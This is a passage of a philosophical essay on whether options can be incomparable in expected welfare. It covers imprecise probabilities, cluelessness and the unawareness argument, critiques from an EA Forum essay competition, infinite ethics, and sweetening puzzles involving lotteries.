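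Two *different* states can have the same range of expected values and still be incomparable. Let gamble B pay 10 if the event doesn't happen and nothing if it does. Its expected value is 6 when the event has probability 0.4, and 4 when the event has probability 0.6. A and B both range from 4 to 6, but A minus B is −2 at the first probability and +2 at the second. As with the two versions of a meal, the separate ranges don't determine how the options compare.

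After this exchange, Grilo agreed that an infinitesimal change to one of two identical states could make their expected welfare incomparable under DiGiovanni's framework. This is a large concession because *All pains are comparable?* relies on the neighbour premise, which is false in that framework. Grilo can't use the premise to argue against someone who accepts imprecise probabilities unless he first shows that probabilities are exact.

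Grilo still maintains that it doesn't follow that any two interventions are incomparable. He thinks the ranges for changes in expected welfare are narrow enough to allow any comparison that matters for a decision, though often with a lot of ordinary uncertainty. He is right about the first point, since the table contains both comparable and incomparable options. But a narrow range isn't always enough for a comparison. The side bet's range is only 0.0000004 units wide, and it crosses zero. A range from 1 to 1,000,000 is far wider, but every value in it favours the same option. His claim requires ranges that are narrow compared with their distance from zero, and whether real actions have such ranges depends on the evidence about their effects.

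### Two objects that nobody has weighed

Grilo and DiGiovanni also argued about an example involving mass. Grilo imagined holding two seemingly identical objects whose masses differ by one milligram. Without a scale, any guess about which is heavier would be arbitrary. He thought their expected masses could still be compared, and that the same could be true of two actions whose effects on welfare we struggle to compare.

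In *All of Anthony DiGiovanni's Comments + Replies*, DiGiovanni distinguishes the actual masses of two objects from their expected masses. The actual masses are comparable, because one object must be lighter than, heavier than or as heavy as the other. Expected mass depends on a person's evidence, and if that evidence gives her no way to compare the two objects, their expected masses are incomparable.

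Grilo gave two arguments against this. One was that expected masses must be comparable because possible masses are, and an expected mass is an average of possible masses weighted by their probabilities. This argument works if there is only one set of weights but fails if there are several, as gamble A shows. Both of its possible results, 10 and 0, are comparable with a sure 4.01, but its expected value isn't.

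His other argument was about better evidence. Ten thousand years ago, nobody could have told which of two one-kilogram rocks was heavier if their masses differed by 10⁻⁶ kg, but some modern balances can detect differences of 10⁻⁸ kg. Grilo concluded that the rocks' expected masses were already comparable ten thousand years ago, and that the degree of imprecision should depend on what it is physically possible to find out.

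This changes what "expected" means, because it relies on evidence that nobody had ten thousand years ago. If we used evidence from the best possible instrument, the expected mass would be close to the actual mass, and nobody disputes that actual masses are comparable. A chooser needs a comparison she can make now. DiGiovanni added that she also has no idea which way the new evidence would point. On any one probability function, the estimate she expects to have after weighing the rocks equals her estimate now, so if the functions disagree today, the prospect of weighing the rocks doesn't make them agree.

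Grilo accepted that two masses might be incomparable if they differed by only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ kg, though he thought that this would never matter in practice. He mentioned that the current upper bound on the mass of a graviton, a hypothetical particle that would carry gravity, is about 10⁻⁶⁷ kg. His concession fits badly with the neighbour premise. In the argument about electrons, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ m is supposed to guarantee that two states are comparable, whereas Grilo thinks that an extremely small difference is the only thing that might prevent two masses from being compared.

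Even so, DiGiovanni may have conceded too little. Suppose you know that one of two objects is 10⁻⁶ kg heavier, but they look and feel exactly alike. If the probability that the left one is heavier is p, the expected difference is (2p − 1) × 10⁻⁶ kg, the same formula as for the side bet. If p could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected masses are incomparable. But your evidence about the two objects is the same, so there seems to be no reason to include a probability function on which the left one is more likely to be heavier. It seems that p should be exactly ½, as for a fair coin, in which case the expected masses are equal.

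We can check this with the small-improvement test. If someone sprinkles a speck of dust on the left object, it seems right to say that it is now heavier in expectation than the right one, however light the dust is, as we would expect if the two were equal before. But suppose the right object is instead a lump of unfamiliar metal that feels about as heavy as the left one but is smaller and differently shaped. You might have some reasons to suspect that you are overestimating its weight and others to suspect that you are underestimating it. A speck of dust on the left object then no longer seems to settle which is heavier in expectation.

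The analogy therefore supports Grilo's view best when the evidence about two options is symmetrical. But an action's good and bad effects usually come about in different ways, with different evidence for each, so most comparisons between actions are more like the one with the lump of metal.

### Whether "practically the same" is a verdict

DiGiovanni asked how one should compare the two masses *now*. Grilo said they were practically, though not exactly, the same. He meant that, if he couldn't gather more evidence, he would make the same decisions whether the masses were exactly equal or differed by 10⁻⁶ kg. DiGiovanni replied that this is consistent with the expected masses being incomparable.

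We can make Grilo's phrase more exact by calling two options practically the same if, on every function in the representor, their expected values differ by at most some small amount δ. A theory can use this definition because a chooser who takes either option loses at most δ in expectation on every function, which means it is rarely worth spending much to find out which is better. If δ is a millionth of a unit, A is practically the same as A with the side bet.

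If two options are practically the same, one may still be better than, worse than, equal to or incomparable with the other. Being practically the same is therefore not a fourth way for options to compare, or a substitute for equality. It also isn't transitive. In a row of a million and one objects, each 10⁻⁶ kg heavier than the one before, neighbours are practically the same, but the last is 1 kg heavier than the first. If we treated "practically the same" as "equally good" at each step of one of Grilo's chains, we would have a sorites argument.

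Grilo also wanted to describe altruistic interventions as practically the same when comparing them feels very arbitrary. But an arbitrary comparison can have high stakes. We know that the two objects differ by only a milligram, but not which is heavier. Suppose instead that one health programme produces 1,000 more units of expected welfare than another under one probability function, and 1,000 fewer under a second. Choosing between the programmes may feel just as arbitrary, but someone who calls them practically the same could be giving up 1,000 units of expected welfare.

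## Whether real actions can be compared by their effects on all welfare

Artificial gambles can be incomparable in expected value. Real actions may be incomparable too, depending on how much we know about their consequences. To compare two actions by their effects on all welfare, we have to compare the whole histories that might follow them, and these can differ enormously even when the actions hardly differ.

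### Small differences now, large differences later

Suppose a man holds a lift for a stranger and delays her by three seconds. If she and her partner conceive a child that night, the delay will probably change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child will delay thousands of other people, some of whom will also have children. If the child and all their descendants have two children each, and no relatives marry each other, the twentieth generation will contain 2²⁰ people, or about a million. Most people alive a few centuries from now might exist only because of the delay.

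Much smaller changes can have the same result, because disturbances in chaotic systems such as the weather grow exponentially. In a simple model where a disturbance doubles every day, a displacement of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ m grows to a metre in about 332 days, since 2³³² is roughly 10¹⁰⁰.

Grilo's tiny steps link momentary states. Even if any two neighbouring momentary states are comparable in welfare, the histories that follow them may not be. Two histories that are almost identical until Tuesday but contain entirely different people in the year 2500 aren't neighbours, so the premise that neighbours are comparable doesn't apply to them.

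### Lenman's worry and Greaves's distinction

James Lenman uses cases like this in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) to criticise the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. The bandit's mercy contributed to the deaths of millions, and nobody knows what else will follow from it. We can foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences, and that part seems to be very weak evidence about which action is best overall.

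One reply is that we should choose by expected consequences, and that the unforeseeable ones cancel out. Suppose helping a stranger across the road brings a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit of welfare. It also changes who is born, which is equally likely to add or subtract a million units. The expected gain from helping is

1 + ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000,000 = 1

Helping is therefore better in expectation, although it has only an even chance of turning out better.

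Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that this reply works for what she calls simple cluelessness, where we have no more reason to expect a given unforeseen effect from one action than from the other. Helping the stranger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and we have no evidence that either is more likely to.

The reply doesn't work for what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. In such cases, we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects would tend to be better, other reasons to think that the alternative's would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Giving malaria nets to families may be an example. The nets save children's lives, which could make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population could make a country richer or strain its resources, and would probably eat more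 animals. These effects are systematic and there is evidence on each side, so we can't treat them as equally likely to favour either action.

If the direct benefit of some nets is 100 units and reasonable estimates of the other effects run from −1,000 to +1,000, the total runs from −900 to +1,100. Under the unanimity rule, which decision theorists call maximality, giving the nets is incomparable with doing nothing. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argues that many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, seem to be in tension with this rule. He concludes that no compelling decision theory both fits a focus on the long-term future and fully accounts for our uncertainty about it.

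### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni thinks the problem affects every choice, because of what he calls unawareness. We can imagine some outcomes only coarsely. "Humanity spreads through space", for example, covers both wonderful and terrible histories. Other outcomes haven't occurred to us at all. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises, roughly as follows:

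1. **Normative premise:** we are justified in preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds only if we "expect" that, if we could weigh up all their possible consequences, we would give A the higher expected value.
2. **Conceptual premise:** if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no case for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal, so the two are incomparable.
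3. **Empirical premise:** because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions is that coarse.
4. Therefore we are not justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

He puts "expect" in quotation marks because he means it loosely. A rough weighing of the considerations could be enough for such an expectation, which doesn't require knowledge or an exact number. He admits that it isn't clear exactly what such an expectation is.

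He supports the empirical premise by pointing out that very little constrains how we should model possibilities we haven't thought of. The ones we have thought of may also be a biased sample, since people tend to notice hypotheses they find interesting. People who try to improve the world impartially have also repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good action look bad.

One of his examples is saving money for future opportunities to do good. Even this seemingly very safe action could have a bad effect, because other people might copy the saver and so fail to fund something urgent that would have gone very well. It is hard to say how likely this is compared with the intended benefit.

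DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide us when total consequences can't, so he doesn't conclude that nothing we do matters. He also told a commenter that we are probably clueless about every pair of actions at present, and that much more evidence and better models might change this for some pairs.

### Whether unknown effects cancel

William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, accepts that any action could do great harm by changing who is born, but thinks the chance of doing more good than expected cancels this out, leaving the effects we can estimate. DiGiovanni replies that having no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall does not by itself give us a reason to treat the two possibilities as exactly balanced. He adds that becoming aware of a new possible consequence should change our view of the ones we are still unaware of, and so break the symmetry.

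The second of these points is weaker than it looks, because someone with exact probabilities can put the expected sum of the unknown effects at zero today and still expect to revise that estimate tomorrow. If a discovery is equally likely to move the estimate to +10 or −10, today's estimate is ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. So DiGiovanni has to show that our present evidence is already lopsided in several directions.

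Robi Rahman commented that if we know our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests several different corrections and that it is ambiguous what the overall correction should be. This is what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. His reply works if the unknown effects are like the effects of malaria nets on population, but not if they are like the effect of holding a lift on who is born.

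### Whether a best guess is enough

Another critic, Lewis, argues that our guesses about which actions are better are at least slightly more reliable than chance, like forecasters' guesses about geopolitics, and that this is enough to base choices on. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that such guesses track total consequences. Forecasters can check their predictions about an election against the result, but nobody has ever observed the total welfare of a history. The success of short-term forecasts is some evidence for our guesses. He weighs this against the possibility that our guesses systematically track something other than the truth, and against the results of explicit models, which have to cover an extremely complex set of consequences. He doesn't think we can say which side is stronger.

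Being right more often than not also isn't enough if mistakes do more harm than correct choices do good. Suppose someone picks the better action 51% of the time and gains 100 units, and picks the worse one 49% of the time and loses 110. The average result is 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 110 = −2.9. So to rely on a guess about which action is better, we also need some idea of how much we would gain if the guess is right and lose if it is wrong.

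DiGiovanni gives a similar answer to people who say that we have to choose something anyway. A person facing two unmarked doors must walk through one or stay where she is, but that doesn't give her a reason to think the left door is better.

### Ordinary decisions

Ignorance of this kind may not be enough to make actions incomparable, because it also affects everyday decisions. Ngo points out that we can't precisely model even fairly simple problems and are unaware of some of what matters in them, yet presumably we aren't clueless about them. DiGiovanni agrees that everyday problems differ only in degree from comparing actions by their effects on all welfare. He argues that two options become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in a coarse model's details. He thinks everyday comparisons usually don't depend on such choices, because we understand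 the mechanisms better and have a record of success.

Grilo made a related objection using dice. A die can stop in an enormous number of exact positions, and nobody is aware of them individually, but the probability of rolling a six is still one in six. DiGiovanni replied that the exact position doesn't matter to someone who rolls a die, because they care only about which face is on top. An impartial altruist cares about everyone's welfare across all of space and time, so she needs to know the details that a coarse description leaves out.

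This is a good reply, but it also limits what success in ordinary decisions can prove. A seat belt is clearly better than no seat belt for avoiding injury. It doesn't follow that wearing one is better for total welfare, because it also affects who is born and how many animals they eat. On the unawareness argument, we can make the first comparison but not the second. A critic can still ask how anyone knows that the unknown part of an everyday problem is small, since by definition we can't inspect it.

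### Verdicts that seem obvious

Chappell and Mogensen both suggest that some actions are so obviously better than others that we should reject any argument to the contrary. DiGiovanni thinks we can't directly perceive which action has better total consequences, so we have to judge from our beliefs about them. On this view, the consequences are too complex for us to trust a feeling about how they add up.

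As an extreme case, Grilo compared donating to a shrimp charity with killing his family, his friends and himself, and thought it obvious that donating would be better for total welfare. DiGiovanni agreed that the killing would obviously be wrong, but because of moral norms other than promoting total welfare, and denied that anything is obvious about welfare across the cosmos. Their disagreement is hard to settle by intuition, since someone horrified by murder will find it difficult to consider only its effects on total welfare.

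DiGiovanni's premises also rest partly on judgements that people could doubt, such as the judgement that preferring an action without the right kind of expectation is unacceptably arbitrary. Someone may be surer that murder lowers expected welfare than that this standard is correct. But then they should be able to explain why they are sure about murder's effect on the welfare of people and animals living ten thousand years from now.

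### Grilo's narrow ranges

In a July 2026 comment on DiGiovanni's summary, Grilo wrote that the argument didn't concern him because it relies on unsharp probabilities, and he thinks probabilities should be sharp. If that objection fails, he falls back on his claim that the ranges for real actions are narrow enough for decisions.

His own estimates show how narrow the ranges of probabilities would have to be. He thinks the vast majority of actions have only slightly more than a 50% chance of being beneficial, because they probably reduce the number of wild animals, whose lives he thinks are slightly more likely to be bad than good. Suppose the chance is 50.1%, and gains and losses would be equally large. If the evidence permitted any figure from 49.9% to 50.3%, the action would be incomparable with doing nothing, even though that range is only 0.4 percentage points wide.

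Grilo had also written that donating to the shrimp charity was robustly beneficial in expectation. About six months later, he said he had been a bit overconfident. The charity mainly gets farms to stun shrimp electrically before slaughter, and he no longer knew whether this raised or lowered total welfare, because its effects on soil animals were uncertain. He now prioritizes research on those animals. His change of mind is consistent with having exact probabilities, since the expected value of an action can change sign as someone learns more. But it also fits the pattern DiGiovanni describes, and it concerned one of the interventions Grilo had thought hardest about.

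### Actions that are never best

In August 2026, the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument, with DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen as judges. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds, and they didn't award an additional prize of up to $50,000.

Thornley (2026) won with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which argues against both the normative premise and the step from the premises to the conclusion. Thornley imagines a claim about which we are so clueless that its probability p could reasonably be below 1% or above 99%. We can save 100 lives if the claim is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. The table gives the expected number of lives saved.

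| Option | p = 0.005 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin between the first two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For each of the first two options, there is some reasonable probability at which it is worse than saving one life for certain. The normative premise therefore implies that we can't justify preferring either option to saving the one life. But saving one life for certain isn't the best option at any probability, and Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose it. If so, the normative premise is false.

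The last row is a problem even for someone who keeps the premise. The coin flip saves 50 lives in expectation whatever p is, so on every function it is better than saving one life. Thornley cites a general result from David Pearce (1984). Under certain conditions, such as having finitely many basic actions, any action that is not best on any function is worse on every function than some random mixture of actions. So if even one real action is never best, we are justified in preferring something to it, which contradicts the conclusion. It also contradicts the empirical premise if "any two actions" includes coin flips.

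It is harder to find a real action that is never best. Thornley suggests giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, because hardly anyone would conclude on reflection that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that $5 could still tie for best, even if it isn't *uniquely* best. Thornley agreed and withdrew the test. He still thinks that no amount of reflection would lead him to rank the $5 donation highest among everything he could do, but admits that this is harder to check.

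Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable probability function, such as the one we would use if forced to give numbers. Clifton considers this very weak support, since the same action might look terrible on another function. He also dislikes preferring a coin flip to an option when neither result of the flip is preferable to that option, because the reason for following the coin disappears once it has landed.

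### Degrees of preference

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, Vinding (2026) also attacks the step to the conclusion by arguing against the unanimity rule. Suppose an action's expected effect could be anything from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing the lifelong torture of a whole group. Under the rule, this action is incomparable with doing nothing. Vinding finds this implausible and thinks we should prefer the action to a high degree.

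One measure he proposes divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by half the ranges' combined width. If an action's range runs from −1 to 999,999, its midpoint is 499,999 and its width is 1,000,000. Doing nothing has a range of 0 to 0, so its midpoint and width are both 0. Compared with doing nothing, the action scores 499,999 ÷ 500,000, or 0.999998.

Clifton objects that this measure can give a different result when we add the same background consequences to both actions. In an example of Vinding's own, the background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under four probability functions.

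| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint at first, but B has the higher one once the background is included. Vinding replies that the reversal may be principled, since our expectations concern total outcomes. But when we compare actions by their effects on all welfare, the background is everything in the universe that neither action affects. It would be very odd if our choice between two charities depended on distant galaxies that neither affects. This problem comes from comparing separate ranges, as it did for Grilo's two identical states. Taking the midpoint of the *differences* between A and B avoids it, but Clifton notes that this rule can rank options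 in a circle.

DiGiovanni has some sympathy with Vinding's criticism of the unanimity rule but doubts that degrees of preference would help. When he weighs the reasons for and against an action, he can't say whether the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end, so it is also unclear whether the degree of preference is positive or negative. Vinding accepts that some comparisons will be unclear in this way, though fewer than under the unanimity rule.

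He also argues that the rule has trouble with everyday goals. Exotic possibilities, such as that we live in a computer simulation, might prevent unanimity even about whether safety precautions reduce injuries. If the rule does give a verdict for small goals, that verdict must suddenly disappear at some point as we consider longer periods. DiGiovanni can reply that this point is vague, as he says the boundaries of a representor are.

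### Setting some effects aside

The essay published under the name Impartial Partially, which shared second prize with Vinding's, rejects the normative premise. It defends a form of "bracketing", the idea that we should base decisions on the consequences we aren't clueless about. According to Aldred and Tremlett, in this version we consider how an action affects each person separately, and we should choose it if it is better for someone and we can't say that it is worse for anyone in particular.

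For example, donating a bed net might protect a particular child from malaria. The donation will also affect billions of future people, but suppose we are clueless about whether it is good or bad for any given one of them. Then only the child's interests give us a reason to choose, and they favour donating the net. This reasoning offers a way to act for other people's sake even when the histories with and without the donation remain incomparable in total welfare.

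Mogensen wasn't convinced that the verdicts are independent of how we identify people. We could invent a name for whoever will be standing in a certain place if we don't donate. We might then be certain that donating is worse for the person with that name, even though we have no idea who they are. DiGiovanni came to think better of this form of bracketing, but he doubts it will guide many choices, since a donation seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

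Two essays on the judges' shortlist take other approaches. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West questions how the argument models unawareness. When an argument changes his view of an action, he often already had all the relevant facts but hadn't combined them. He therefore treats his estimates as the latest results of an unfinished calculation. Such results can be useful if each step brings the calculation closer to the answer, but they deserve little trust if each new argument reverses the last one.

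Toby Crisford's essay, *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), considers the pragmatic response that if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over another, so we lose nothing by assuming that it is wrong. Crisford notes DiGiovanni's reply that we do lose something if we have other reasons for acting, such as honesty, and let a guess about total welfare override them when impartial reasons don't favor any action.

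### Worlds with infinitely many people

Even if we knew two histories fully and so needed no probabilities, they may be incomparable if the universe contains infinitely many people. Askell (2018) points out in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that current evidence is consistent with an infinite universe and that some theories of the universe's early expansion imply that it is infinite. Total welfare is then often undefined, for example when the sum depends on the order of its terms, as in the Pasadena game.

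Askell shows that four assumptions make most infinite worlds incomparable:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the first while none is worse off, the first world is better.
- **Transitivity:** "at least as good as" is transitive.
- **Permutation:** for any pair of worlds, there could be another pair with exactly the same pattern of lives but with different people living them.
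- **Qualitativeness:** if one world is at least as good as another, the same is true of any pair with the same pattern.

An example shows how they conflict with completeness. Infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, all have good lives. In world A, the odd-numbered people each get an extra 10⁻¹⁰⁰ units of welfare, and in world B the even-numbered people do instead. Suppose that A is at least as good as B.

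1. By permutation, there could be a pair of worlds, A′ and B′, with the same pattern as A and B. In A′, the extra welfare goes to people 4, 8, 12 and so on, and in B′ it goes to everyone else. In both pairs, infinitely many people get it only in the first world, and infinitely many get it only in the second.
2. By qualitativeness, A′ is at least as good as B′.
3. By Pareto, B is better than A′, because everyone who gets the extra in A′ also gets it in B, and so do people 2, 6, 10 and so on.
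4. By Pareto, B′ is better than A, because all the odd-numbered people get the extra in B′, and so do people 2, 6, 10 and so on.
5. So B is better than A′, A′ is at least as good as B′, and B′ is better than A. By transitivity, B is better than A, which contradicts the supposition.

The same reasoning shows that B isn't at least as good as A, so the two worlds are incomparable, even though nobody's welfare differs between them by more than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. So if we accept Askell's assumptions, the neighbour premise is false of infinite worlds, even when every life has an exact amount of welfare and we know all the facts.

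Grilo could say that A and B aren't neighbours, because they differ in infinitely many places. But if each of his steps moves only one electron, a finite chain of steps changes only finitely many things, so it can't connect two universes that differ in infinitely many places. To reach every state of an infinite universe, he needs steps that change infinitely many things at once, and some of those steps will be like the step from A to B.

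Someone who wants to avoid this result must reject one of the assumptions. One option is to rank worlds by adding up welfare across larger and larger regions of space and time, but this can conflict with Pareto. In one example, infinitely many immortal people are all happy at first, then one starts to suffer and the suffering spreads outwards forever. At every moment, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, but every person has a finite period of happiness followed by endless suffering. A ranking based on moments places this world above one in which happiness spreads through a suffering population, although everyone would be better off in the other world. Askell thinks we should give up such rankings and keep Pareto, because what matters is how people's lives go.

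If an action affects only finitely many people, we might be able to add up the differences it makes to them and ignore everyone else. But an action that changes who is born may go on doing so forever. In *Chaos, ad infinitum*, Hayden Wilkinson argues that Greaves's answer to chaotic effects and the usual methods for comparing infinite worlds each work alone, but fail when the universe is both chaotic and infinite.

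Suppose an action produces a foreseeable gain of 100 units over the alternative, and after that each successive place in the universe is equally likely to gain or lose 1 unit, independently of the others. Under one common rule, the action has the better outcome if the running total eventually stays above zero. But a total that changes at random in this way will, with probability 1, keep crossing zero forever. The rule therefore almost certainly fails to rank the two outcomes, however large the foreseeable gain.

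Wilkinson thinks we can solve this problem, but only if we accept some peculiar implications about how to add up value. We could take the *expected* difference at each place before adding. This gives 100 + 0 + 0 + …, so the action is better in expectation. We would then have to say that one action is better than another even though, with probability 1, its outcome will be neither better than the other's, nor worse, nor equally good.

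## Arguments from risk and choice

An action can be better in expectation even though its outcome is certain to be incomparable with the alternative's. Wilkinson's example involves an infinite universe, but in 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a simpler one that uses only a coin toss. Some philosophers have since argued against incomparability based on how it affects choices under risk, or choices made one after another. Their arguments don't use a chain of states, so they could succeed even if every argument from tiny steps fails.

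### Hare's coin

Suppose Patricia's possible lives as an artist (A) and a banker (B) are incomparable, and remain so if either comes with an extra $1,000 (A+ and B+). A fair coin will decide her career, and she can choose between two lotteries.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sugared lottery | A+ | B+ |
| Plain lottery | B | A |

Both lotteries give her an even chance of each career, but only the sugared one adds $1,000, which seems to make it better. The principle behind this verdict is stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Here both lotteries give a ½ chance of a life at least as good as A, but the chance of a life at least as good as A+ is ½ in the sugared lottery and zero in the plain one.

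There is also a reason to think Patricia needn't prefer the sugared lottery. It gives her A+ instead of B if the coin lands heads, and B+ instead of A if the coin lands tails, and neither is an improvement. She therefore knows before the toss that the sugared lottery won't give her a better life than the plain one would.

One argument for this second verdict is that Patricia may defer to a version of herself who has seen how the coin landed, and who wouldn't prefer the sugared result. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reply in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that we can't always defer in this way. Suppose one lottery gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. After the toss, Patricia will certainly prefer one lottery's result to the other's, but before it she should be indifferent. Or suppose she can bet on heads or on tails, winning $1 if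 she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She knows she will later wish she had made one of the bets, but she should still decline both. Someone could limit deference to cases where the informed self would have no preference, but they would need to explain why.

Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that we should use stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are non-comparable. He also tried to show that judging lotteries state by state leads to circular preferences. Francis and Gustafsson found a flaw in his example and constructed one that works. Their example has three equally likely states and uses the rule that a lottery is better if its outcome is better in some state and not worse in any.

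| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Lottery 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Lottery 3 | B | A | A+ |

Lottery 1 gives a better life than lottery 2 in state 1 and an incomparable life in the other two states, so the rule ranks lottery 1 above lottery 2. By the same reasoning, it ranks lottery 2 above lottery 3 and lottery 3 above lottery 1. But by stochastic dominance all three are equally good, because each gives a one-in-three chance of each of A, A+ and B. A critic can avoid this cycle by claiming only that Patricia *needn't* prefer the sugared lottery. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the usual reason for this weaker claim, that choosing the sugared lottery won't get her anything she prefers, also supports the stronger rule.

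### Swapping the apple and the orange

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the sugared lottery. Suppose you can't compare an apple with an orange, but you find both better than poison in every respect. If a fair coin decides whether you get the apple or the poison, it seems not to matter which side brings which. The same goes for the orange and the poison. It follows that it doesn't matter which side brings which for the apple and the orange either. To see why, take four gambles over three equally likely states.

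| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only in that a fruit and the poison have swapped places. So each gamble is exactly as good as the next, and by transitivity gamble 1 is as good as gamble 4. But the only difference between gambles 1 and 4 is that the apple and the orange have swapped places.

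In Patricia's case, this means that the plain lottery is exactly as good as a lottery that gives A on heads and B on tails. The sugared lottery has a better outcome than this second lottery whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is also better than the plain lottery. The argument relies on the sure-thing principle, which lets us ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Some decision theorists reject this principle for unrelated reasons, but rejecting it only to block this argument means giving up a lot to defend one verdict.

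The sugared lottery is also better on Rabinowicz's account of parity, if each permissible ranking compares lotteries by expected value. Suppose there are two permissible rankings and an extra $1,000 is worth 1 unit on both.

| Permissible ranking | Heads: A+ minus B | Tails: B+ minus A | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 10, B is worth 8 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| A is worth 8, B is worth 10 | −1 | +3 | +1 |

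The rankings disagree about the outcomes on heads and about the outcomes on tails, so neither pair of outcomes is ranked. Yet both rankings put the sugared lottery ahead by 1 unit in expectation, because each ranking puts it behind on one side of the coin and ahead by a larger margin on the other. Looking at heads and tails separately hides this difference in margins.

Hare's puzzle is therefore a weak argument against incomparability. Someone who thinks the two careers are incomparable can prefer the sugared lottery, as Hare, Bader and Rabinowicz all allow. The puzzle is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to keep both verdicts. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody develops this kind of puzzle into an impossibility result, which says that several independently plausible constraints on a decision theory can't all hold.

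### Sharing the risk between two people

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use the puzzle to argue against incomparability itself. Suppose one coin toss decides the careers of both Patricia and her brother Paul, and that A and B are incomparable lives for each of them.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Split lottery | Patricia A, Paul B | Patricia B, Paul A |
| Matched lottery | Patricia A+, Paul A | Patricia B, Paul B |

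Each sibling has an even chance of each career in both lotteries, but the matched lottery gives Patricia an extra $1,000 if she becomes an artist. Her prospects are better, and Paul's are the same, so the matched lottery seems better overall.

But the split lottery always produces one artist and one banker, whereas the matched lottery produces two artists or two bankers. If the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable, one of each seems incomparable with two artists and with two bankers. An extra $1,000 is too little to change that. So no outcome of the matched lottery is better than *any* outcome of the split lottery. In Hare's case, by contrast, the A+ in the sugared lottery is better than the A in the plain one, although they come up on different sides of the coin.

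The argument has four main premises:

- **Negative dominance:** one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
- **Personal good:** if everyone is equally likely to exist in both lotteries, and one lottery gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones, that lottery is better.
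- **Incomparability transmission:** if two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, the outcomes are incomparable.
- **Small improvements:** if an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make someone in it slightly better or worse off and leave it incomparable with both.

A rule that counts an outcome as better whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks some outcomes in a circle. This undermines the reply that two artists, one with an extra $1,000, *are* better than one artist and one banker because Patricia is better off and Paul is not worse off. Suppose A is the artist's life, B is the banker's, A+ is slightly better than A, and A− and B− are slightly worse versions of A and B. With Patricia's life first in each pair, the rule ranks (A, A) above (A−, B), (A−, B) above (B, B−), (B, B−) above (B−, A+), and (B−, A+) above (A, A). In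 each comparison, one sibling is better off and the other's two lives are incomparable. The form of bracketing that considers each person separately uses a similar rule, so it seems open to the same objection.

The argument applies to more than careers. If we replace B with not existing, it counts against the view that adding a person with a barely good life makes a world incomparable with the original. It also applies to populations that differ in, say, total welfare and equality, if we replace each sibling with a large group. This version requires some pairs of distributions to be incomparable however everyone else's lives go. *Share the Sugar* treats this as a modest assumption.

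### From outcomes to expected welfare

A complete ranking of outcomes doesn't automatically rank lotteries, because people who agree about every outcome may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. *Share the Sugar* gives an argument for most of the step from ranking outcomes to ranking lotteries.

Suppose a lottery leads to one population if a fair coin lands heads and a different one if it lands tails. We replace each population with an equally good one of new people, so that nobody could exist under both outcomes. We then move the whole tails population to heads, leaving tails empty. Everyone still has an even chance of living the same life, so by the principle of personal good, the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one.

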